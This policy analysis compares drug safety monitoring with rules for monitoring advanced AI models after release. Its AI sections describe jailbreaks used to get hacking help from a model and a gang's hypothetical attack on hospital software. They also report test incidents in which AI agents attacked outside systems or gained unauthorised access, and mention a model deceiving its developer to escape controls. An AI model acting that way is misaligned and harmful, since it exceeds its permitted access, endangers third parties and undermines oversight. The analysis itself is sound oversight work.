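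### When added risk should decide

A rule requiring developers to withdraw every model that could help someone cause serious harm would remove most of the best models. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and CNAS agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle. Such a rule would be simple to apply, since nobody would need to know what other models could do, but it would take useful models away from defenders even where attackers had plenty of substitutes. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox.

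Added risk is a better guide to whether withdrawing one model will help. If the gang can switch to an equally good model the same afternoon, the suspension doesn't protect the hospital. Customers may switch too, perhaps to a supplier with weaker safeguards. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* observes that strict American controls on earlier technologies, such as night vision equipment and encryption, encouraged buyers to find alternatives and other countries to develop them.

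Both sides in the Fable dispute based their arguments on added risk. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The government compared rivals' models with what an attacker might obtain from the unprotected model, while Anthropic compared them with what Amazon's researchers had actually obtained. Anthropic's comparison is the better way to judge a demonstrated jailbreak. The government's becomes relevant if there is evidence that the same technique, with modest changes, would unlock much more. Testers could check this within days by giving the technique and its variants to skilled attackers, then comparing their success rates, time and cost with those of a group using other models.

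An added-risk test has a serious weakness when many companies' models pose the same danger, because it can excuse each company on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk from the others. How to apply the test depends partly on who is deciding. A developer can withdraw only its own model, so it should consider how much that would reduce the danger. A government can impose the same requirement on every company it regulates, so it should consider the combined effect of all the equivalent models. If they can all write working attacks on hospital software, ordering every developer to add a filter makes more sense than ordering one developer to withdraw its model.

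The AI Act allows for this approach. It links systemic risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so a developer cannot avoid Article 93 just by showing that its rivals are equally dangerous. The American order covered only one company. No order would reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If those copies are as capable as the hosted models, even a measure covering every hosted model would achieve much less.

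Added risk should also matter less for a patch than for a withdrawal. A good filter inconveniences honest users relatively little, and if each developer waited for its rivals to act first, none of them would add one. But a patch still has to prevent enough harm to justify its false alarms. If Moussouris was right about Amazon's technique, the new filter on Fable 5 made the model slightly less useful to defenders and did almost nothing to hinder attackers.

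The developer of the January model would face the decision on 20 September, when the researcher publishes the method and the filter is still two weeks away. If no other available model can produce the same attacks, the developer should at least suspend automated coding tasks for customers it has not vetted, and shut the model down if the method still works. If criminals can already produce the same attacks with a model they can download, a two-week suspension would protect the hospital very little. The developer would then protect more people by helping the software makers fix the flaws quickly, but it should still finish the filter.

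## How medicines are monitored after approval

Drug regulators have spent more than sixty years deciding when a newly discovered danger justifies warning people about a medicine, restricting it or withdrawing it. This work, called pharmacovigilance, involves collecting and assessing evidence of harm from medicines after approval, and acting on it. A company must keep looking for harmful effects as long as it sells a drug, even if nobody has reported a problem.

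### Why trials miss rare harms

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the monitoring of approved medicines in the European Union. According to EMA's *Pharmacovigilance*, companies test a medicine before approval on a fairly small number of carefully selected patients for a limited time. Once it is approved, many more people take it, often for longer and together with other medicines, and new side effects may appear.

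A formula called the rule of three shows how much a trial can miss. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of patients. The chance that none of n patients in a trial develops it is (1 − p)^n, just as it was for a run of failed hacking attempts. To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values of p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If a million people then take it, up to 1,000 could have liver failure.

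The limit is looser for harms that take time to develop. Under international guidelines from 1994, companies generally need at least 100 patients who have taken a long-term medicine for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular harm, its rate over a year could still be 3%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 people, but advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a trial never tested patients' livers, a count of zero liver injuries is weak evidence that the drug doesn't cause them.

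The rule also works badly for harms that have other common causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study that regulators required after approving an inhaled painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule would put the upper limit on the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group who had not taken it.

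Regulators use the rule when they decide how common a label should say a side effect is, which can make a rare reaction seem more common than it is. Suppose a trial of 2,000 patients finds no cases of a reaction, and doctors report a few after approval. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.5 per 1,000, so the reaction is labelled "uncommon", even if it really affects one patient in 100,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges this problem but notes that regulatory guidance rejects the alternative of calculating frequencies from doctors' reports.

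### Thalidomide

The modern system is largely a response to thalidomide. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the drug in 1957 as a sedative, and customers could at first buy it without a prescription. Many women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 doctors were reporting nerve damage in patients. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, told the company he suspected the drug caused severe malformations, particularly missing or shortened limbs. The company withdrew it in West Germany later that month. The drug had injured about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

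The Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took thalidomide had multiple severe malformations. He put the usual rate of malformations at about 1.5%. His figure came only from his own practice, but if it was roughly right, the harm was common enough that a study of 14 such pregnancies would have had a 96% chance of including at least one affected baby. The rule of three applies only to the kind of patient in the trial, and nobody had properly tested thalidomide in early pregnancy.

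It is harder to say whether the company could have discovered the danger. Some drug makers in the 1950s tested medicines on pregnant animals, but thalidomide causes few birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory species. Researchers later found that it causes them in rabbits. Under the development risks defence, a court would have had to decide whether anyone at the time had reason to try another species.

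The United States largely avoided the harm caused by thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and refused to approve the drug. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to report harmful effects after approval. Britain began collecting doctors' reports of suspected harmful effects, submitted on yellow cards, in 1964, and the World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme in 1968.

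### Reports, deadlines and a responsible person

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the European Union must plan its monitoring before approval. Its application includes a risk management plan, which lists the drug's known and suspected risks and any missing information, and sets out studies to fill the gaps. The company must also appoint a qualified person who lives in the Union and is responsible for its monitoring system.

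Once a drug is on sale, much of the new evidence comes from spontaneous reports. A doctor or patient who suspects that a drug caused harm tells the company or the national regulator, without having to prove it. In Europe these reports go into EudraVigilance, EMA's database. Medicines under extra scrutiny, including new types, have a black triangle on their leaflets to encourage reports. The triangle usually stays for five years, and more than 300 products had one in April 2017.

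The American rules in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* require companies to review safety information from any source, including unpublished scientific papers. Companies must report harmful events whether or not they think the drug was responsible, including those from deliberate overdoses and drug abuse. An event is "unexpected" if the label does not list it or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, if a label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

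| Requirement | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days if also unexpected |
| Other reactions | Report non-serious ones within 90 days | Report every quarter for three years, then annually |
| Periodic review of all the evidence | Usually every six months for two years, annually for two more, then every three years | Part of the quarterly and annual reports |
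| Responsible person | Named qualified person | Written procedures, but no equivalent named person |

A European periodic report weighs all the evidence of benefit and harm so far, including evidence from unapproved uses. Regulators can change the schedule according to the risk, and they exempt many generic medicines from routine reports.

American companies must also investigate every serious and unexpected event they report, and send any new information within another 15 days. They must keep their records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug if the company fails to keep records or submit reports. A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason for a company to stay silent.

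Reports alone often cannot show whether a drug caused the harm, so regulators can require a post-authorisation safety study. EUPATI's *Pharmacovigilance monitoring the safety of medicines* defines the term broadly to include studies that identify a hazard, measure its size or check whether earlier safety measures worked. A regulator can make such a study a condition of approval, or ask for one when a new concern arises.

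### Calculating a signal

Nobody can carefully investigate every possible link between a drug and a reaction, so analysts look for pairs that are reported together unusually often. A signal is information suggesting a new link, or a new aspect of a known one, that is plausible enough to justify checking. One common method, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs.

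Suppose a database contains these invented numbers of reports:

| Drug | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | a = 12 | b = 588 | 600 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The ratio is:

PRR = (a/(a + b)) / (c/(c + d)) = (12/600) / (500/100,000) = 0.02/0.005 = 4

Liver failure therefore makes up four times as large a share of reports for the painkiller as for other drugs. With so few cases, some of the difference could be chance. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 2.3 to 7.1.

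*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if it has a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, is about 26 for the painkiller, well above the threshold.

The result does not mean that the painkiller quadruples the risk of liver failure. The database does not record people who took the drug and stayed well, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out. The 12 reports might come from 10,000 patients or from ten million. Even a high ratio would not prove that the drug caused any of the cases, because doctors might, for example, prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already damaged.

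Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report 12 older cases of liver failure, the ratio rises from 4 to nearly 8, although the drug has not changed. Reports of other side effects can lower the ratio. If the painkiller also causes 600 reported rashes, liver failure falls from 2% to 1% of its reports and the ratio drops to 2, so the drug appears safer for the liver even though its risk of liver failure is the same.

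Analysts can reduce some of these problems by choosing a better comparison. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* used FDA data but compared each drug only with other drugs in reports about colorectal cancer patients, who are more alike than users of medicines in general. It still treats the results as reasons to investigate, not as estimates of risk. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* likewise describes such ratios as a way to generate hypotheses that stronger studies can test.

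### From a new warning to withdrawal

In Europe, EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) meets every month to assess signals. It includes experts from national regulators, independent scientists, and representatives of patients and health professionals. Its mildest response is to keep monitoring the signal. If the evidence is stronger, it can recommend a new warning on the label and a letter to doctors. For example, after two trials suggested that the diabetes drug canagliflozin might increase the risk of toe amputation, the committee first had a letter sent to doctors, then reviewed the whole class of drugs and recommended a warning.

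The next step is to restrict how people use a drug. Regulators limited thiocolchicoside, a muscle relaxant, to low doses for short periods because of concerns about genetic damage. They can also control who supplies a medicine or require regular tests. Bosentan can harm the liver and unborn babies, so its maker had to set up a controlled distribution system to make sure doctors received safety information before prescribing it. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, but only under a programme that required pregnancy tests and contraception.

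Withdrawal is the last resort. EMA's *Levamisole-containing medicinal products* describes a recent case involving tablets sold in Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania to treat parasitic worm infections. Reports and published research suggested that levamisole could cause leukoencephalopathy, a rare but sometimes life-threatening disease of the brain's white matter. EMA opened a review in September 2025 at Romania's request. PRAC recommended withdrawal in February 2026, and a body representing the member states endorsed the recommendation on 26 March.

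The committee had looked for a less restrictive measure, but a warning would have given doctors little to act on, because a single dose could cause the disease, symptoms might take months to appear, and nobody could tell which patients were at greater risk. The drug treated mild infections, and other medicines were available. The same risk might have been acceptable in the only treatment for a deadly cancer.

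### Rofecoxib

American regulators had weaker powers until a dispute over rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. Merck designed it to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers, and the FDA approved it in May 1999.

A trial called VIGOR tested that claim on 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took rofecoxib and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. By 2000 the results showed that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems. However, 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.

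Merck argued that patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on naproxen because naproxen had protected patients' hearts, not because rofecoxib had harmed them. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not directly rule this out. But to explain the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The published paper also reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. The researchers said the other three had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis, but the journal's editors later issued an expression of concern.

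In February 2001 the FDA's advisers recommended telling doctors about the heart findings. The agency then negotiated the wording with Merck while the drug stayed on sale, and the new label did not appear until April 2002.

The APPROVe trial provided clearer evidence. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel from returning, comparing 1,287 patients taking the drug with 1,299 taking a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other events involving blood clots affected 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, a difference of about one extra case for every 140 people treated for a year. The trial's safety monitors recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

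Merck could say that it withdrew rofecoxib within days of the first clear evidence from a long placebo-controlled trial. Its critics said that earlier evidence was already strong enough to act on. Researchers at the University of Bern later combined the earlier trials and found that, in the data available by the end of 2000, rofecoxib had more than doubled the risk of heart attack. The critics had the better case for a prominent warning and a dedicated heart safety trial in 2000. The case for withdrawing the drug at that time is less certain, because some patients had fewer stomach problems on it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

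Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to revealing that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Researchers could detect the effect only by comparing large groups of people. Missing limbs in newborn babies, by contrast, are so unusual that a few cases at one hospital can raise suspicion.

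Congress responded in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The Act lets the FDA require a company to run new studies after approval if safety information justifies them. The FDA can also order a label change. Once notified, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees, and the agency can impose the change if talks fail. For drugs with serious risks, the FDA can require safety programmes, such as limiting supply to trained doctors.

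The same law required the agency to build a system for analysing medical and insurance records, with a target of 100 million people by 2012. These records include patients who took a drug without coming to harm, so analysts can compare rates of harm instead of shares of reports. The FDA could already withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing, or suspend it immediately if there was an imminent hazard.

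### Who pays for an undiscoverable side effect

Careful monitoring cannot prevent harm to the first patients who suffer an unknown side effect. After thalidomide, West Germany decided in 1976 that drug companies should pay for such harm without proof of fault. Under section 84 of its medicines act (in English translation, *Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*), a company is liable if a medicine, used as intended, kills or substantially injures someone through effects that exceed what is tolerable given current medical knowledge. It is also liable if the injury results from labelling or instructions that fall short of that knowledge.

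The section has no exception for side effects that nobody could have discovered. The company can avoid liability if the facts indicate that the harm did not come from the drug's development or manufacture, for instance if a pharmacy stored it badly. It also doesn't have to pay for every serious side effect, because patients may have to accept severe effects from a cancer drug that would be intolerable in a headache tablet.

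If a drug could have caused the injury in the circumstances, the court presumes that it did, unless something else could also explain the injury. Patients can demand the company's information on known and suspected side effects. The extent of this right is still disputed. In February 2026 the Federal Court of Justice was considering how much a vaccine maker had to disclose (Fiedler 2026, *Arzneimittelhaftung*).

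The law caps what companies must pay in return for holding them strictly liable. The maximum is €600,000 for one person, or €36,000 a year as an annuity. For everyone injured by the same drug, the combined maximum is €120 million, or €7.2 million a year. Companies must have insurance or a bank guarantee to cover these amounts.

The total cap is enough to pay only 200 people the individual maximum. If a drug injured 10,000 people who each lost €100,000, each would receive €12,000. They could still sue for more under ordinary negligence law, but would have to prove fault. The caps make the risk insurable, which answers one of the main objections to liability for undiscoverable defects, but they leave victims of a major disaster to bear much of their loss.

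Germany kept this scheme separate when it prepared its new product liability law. The German insurers' association, GDV, welcomed the plan to leave drug liability unchanged. Its members sell the compulsory insurance and have an interest in predictable limits.

In America, a drug company remains responsible for its warnings after approval. The leading case began in 2000, when a clinician in Vermont injected the musician Diana Levine with Phenergan to treat nausea from a migraine, using a quick method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons had to amputate her forearm. A jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label had not warned strongly enough against IV push.

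The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that federal law blocked the claim because the FDA had approved the label. The federal government supported Wyeth in a brief (Department of Justice, *Wyeth v. Levine*). In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. According to the official summary (U.S. Reports, *Wyeth v. Levine*), a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for permission, and there was no evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. The majority noted that Congress had left this responsibility with manufacturers when it gave the FDA its new powers in 2007.

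A company may have a defence if there is clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the warning. Makers of generic copies have more protection. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue them under state law for inadequate labels, because federal rules require generic makers to use the same label as the original drug. A patient's right to compensation can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the original or a copy.

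Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims over rofecoxib, although it had won most of the cases that had gone to trial. The settlement was many times Germany's cap on liability for a single drug.

### How well the system works

Most harm from medicines is never reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. Serious reactions can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. Doctors reported only 4% of the cases to the national monitoring programme. Reporting was much better at one Australian hospital, where reports were made for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

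Under-reporting distorts the reporting ratio less than these figures suggest. If doctors failed to report 94% of every kind of reaction to every drug, the shares would stay the same, but there would be far fewer reported cases. A drug that had caused 200 cases of liver failure would produce about 12 reports, as in the invented example, while one that had caused 30 would produce about two, below the usual minimum of three. Uneven reporting is a bigger problem because it changes the ratio itself.

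Regulators still find many dangers after approval. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee, PRAC, made 453 recommendations in its first six years, just over half of them for label changes, according to a study by agency officials that Citeline reported. Regulators reviewed about 26,000 potential signals over the same period, so most led to no action. These figures measure activity more than success, since a label change helps only if doctors and patients behave differently. The agency has had a strategy since 2017 for studying whether its measures work.

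Few drugs are withdrawn after approval. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 (4.2%) of 528 new active substances approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were later withdrawn, 19 of them for safety reasons. Those 19 cannot include drugs whose dangers nobody had yet found.

The first warning about a medicine can take years to appear. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of withdrawn weight-loss drugs, found a median of ten years between launch and the first report of the harmful reaction. The delay was 38 years for one drug and less than a year for rimonabant. The review covered only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, many of them old, so the delay for a typical new medicine today may be shorter.

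Regulators and companies often take years to withdraw a medicine after the first warning. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide. An earlier study by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), looked at 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. In 47% of cases, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the withdrawal.

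Some delay is reasonable, because a single report seldom proves that a drug was responsible, and withdrawing a useful medicine can also lead to deaths. But regulators did not always wait for strong evidence. In 72% of the 462 withdrawals, the evidence was anecdotal reports. Larger studies might have confirmed the danger or cleared the drug, but patients would have kept taking it while the studies ran.

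## What AI developers must monitor and report, compared with drug makers

Drug companies must report suspected harm to regulators even if they doubt that the drug caused it. Developers of the most advanced AI models have had somewhat similar duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. Most of these duties arise only after an incident, though, and in the example the gang harms nobody until 18 October, almost seven weeks after the researcher learns of the model's hacking ability. A reporting rule could help the patient who dies that day only if discovering a dangerous capability were enough to trigger a report or new tests.

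### Europe's rules for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
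- protect the model and the computers it runs on

Only the third duty involves reporting, and the EU AI Act's Recital 115 ties it to a model whose development or use "causes a serious incident". A newly discovered capability is not an incident, so discovering one does not trigger this duty. The duty to assess risks presumably continues after release, because it covers risks from a model's use, but the article specifies no date or event that requires a developer to test again.

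The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. If the developer later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

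- a change in what the model can do, for instance through new tools or more computing power at use
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- a material improvement in testing methods
- anything else suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

The researcher's September program would fit at least the last of these grounds. A developer that follows the Code must reassess its model once it learns of the program, even if nobody has misused it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers do the full assessment at major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. The list of grounds goes further, because it also covers the January model, which has had no update.

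The deadline is the weak point. A developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", then send it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. In the example, the attack comes only four weeks after the method is published, so the developer might still be working on its reassessment when the patient dies.

The Code also requires a new report every six months on each company's most capable models, but exempts models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access they have) are unchanged. The January developer could argue that its model is exempt because the same weights have the same capabilities. But an unchanged model may have capabilities that nobody has found yet, so the exemption removes the scheduled check where it would be most useful. Some testing would continue, because developers must also run lighter evaluations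 at trigger points they choose, such as after a set time.

Between assessments, developers must monitor their models. They can choose methods such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and watching known malware and public forums. They must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A developer generally cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. If the researcher in the example had been one of these evaluators and reported the method on 1 September, the developer could have delayed publication until about 13 October, nine days after it finished its filter.

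Once harm occurs, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. As with drug reports, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The deadlines also run only from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which the gang has good reason to hide.

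Outsiders can also reach the regulator through the Scientific Panel. The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to the panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. The researcher could take the September finding to a member of the panel before anyone had misused it, although the panel would not have to act.

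### The first use of the European powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and gain access to their models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. By early September it had sent its first requests for information to selected developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests, which followed incidents in the summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

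The Commission has not announced a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market. Yet Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of a model, and Recital 115 mentions incidents caused by development. These passages can be reconciled if the duties apply only to models on the market but cover how those models were developed. On that reading, the duties would not cover an experimental model that never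 reaches the market, even if its developer finds it dangerous. The January model is already on sale, so its developer could not use this argument.

### The American rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model's ability to hack when users ask would not by itself count as a critical safety incident.

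Even the attack on the hospital might not be reportable in California. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One death would not meet that threshold. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) names both SB 53 and the EU AI Act as laws whose high thresholds keep official counts of AI harm too low.

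SB 53 could still require a new assessment indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so their duties depend partly on what they promise. If a company had promised to re-test its models when better elicitation methods appeared, ignoring the September program could breach the law and lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, in time for the January model. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The amended act largely follows California's law, so a dangerous capability alone is unlikely to trigger a report.

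In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That order cannot displace SB 53 by itself, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that. Another executive order, issued on 2 June 2026, provides for a federal clearing house. Executive orders instruct government agencies, and without a statute behind them they cannot require a company to report a discovery or fine it for not reporting one.

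| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Effect of discovering a capability before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | No report, and no explicit trigger for new tests |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | None of its own | New assessment and updated report, with no fixed deadline |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | New assessment only if the developer's own framework promises one |
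| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably the same as in California |

### The drug system, element by element

European drug law is clearer on this question. A company must promptly give regulators any new information that might change the balance between a medicine's benefits and risks, even if no patient has been harmed. A worrying result in laboratory animals can trigger this duty. The other parts of the two systems compare as follows.

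| Element | Medicines | Advanced AI models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | A regulator must approve the drug | The developer files a report, but needs no approval |
| Reports from outsiders | Doctors and patients can report to the company or the regulator | Developers that follow the Code must tell users and others about available reporting channels |
| Who holds the data | Regulators, in large shared databases | Each developer, unless the AI Office asks for them |
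| Studies after release | Regulators can order the company to run them | The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| Changing the warning | The FDA can order a new label | Models have no official label, though the Commission can request restrictions |

Approval makes the biggest difference, because it gives a drug regulator leverage before sales begin. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate an AI model before release and restrict access to it. But if the Commission does nothing, the model goes on sale.

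The difference in data is less one-sided. Drug regulators can compare reports about thousands of products from many companies, while the AI Office mostly sees what each developer sends. Each Model Report comes with at least five random examples from every relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Unlike drug reports, a closed model's records also cover harmless use, so its developer could calculate what share of coding sessions involved an attempted attack and whether that share rose after 20 September. A regulator with access to these figures from several companies could notice a new method spreading before any one company did.

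Using these powers requires staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission can appoint outside experts. These experts could relieve some of the staff shortage.

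### What developers disclose after release

A packet of medicine carries a batch number, so investigators can usually find out what a patient took. They would often struggle to find out which version of a closed model a person used. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers publish about changes to the models they serve. Eight kept public release notes, but only two marked which changes were relevant to safety. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one the developer had tested.

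A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the seven companies that also ran a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version was answering at any given time. Withholding this is a choice, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, which changes if the contents do.

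A model's withdrawal can be equally hard to track. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days.

One person did the scoring, using only public information, though a colleague checked the evidence. Some companies may keep good records that they don't publish. The AI Office or a court could demand those records, but an outside researcher could not, and six of the nine developers have terms of use that forbid or might discourage independent benchmarking.

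Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change". A large shift in capability would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a logged notice. These triggers would improve on current practice for models that developers alter. They would not help with the January model before October, because its developer had changed nothing and other people had learned new ways to use it in September.

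*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database, covering 2020 to 2026. It used software to search the incident reports for signs that companies had done what the AI Act and other rules call for. In 77.1% of cases, it found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Among the incidents serious enough for a report under Article 73, it found no sign of one in 82.9%.

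These figures do not show that most companies broke the law, because the two articles cover "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, and did not yet apply when the incidents happened. A confidential report to a regulator would also not appear in a news story. The study left out malicious misuse, such as attacks like the one on the hospital, and did not test Article 55 or SB 53.

It also found that 87.5% of incidents detected by a company's own monitoring at least partly met Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This is close to circular, because the software counted how an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring. More usefully, it found that companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the others. The true share caught by companies is probably higher, since problems they find and fix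 quietly may never enter the database. But a system that relied only on developers to notice harm would clearly miss a lot of it.

### Counting harms or testing again

Drug monitoring relies on counting cases, so a harm has to happen to several patients and somebody has to connect it with the drug. A catastrophic misuse of AI is unlikely to meet either condition. If such an event happened once in ten years on average, it would take about 30 years to collect the usual drug screen's minimum of three cases. A period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, three years without one are compatible with a true rate of one a year, at 95% confidence.

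A doctor also knows which drugs a patient takes and wants to find the cause of the patient's illness. But the hospital does not know that the gang used a language model, and the gang will not report it. Attackers also adapt to what a regulator publishes, whereas a drug's side effects do not change when doctors learn about them.

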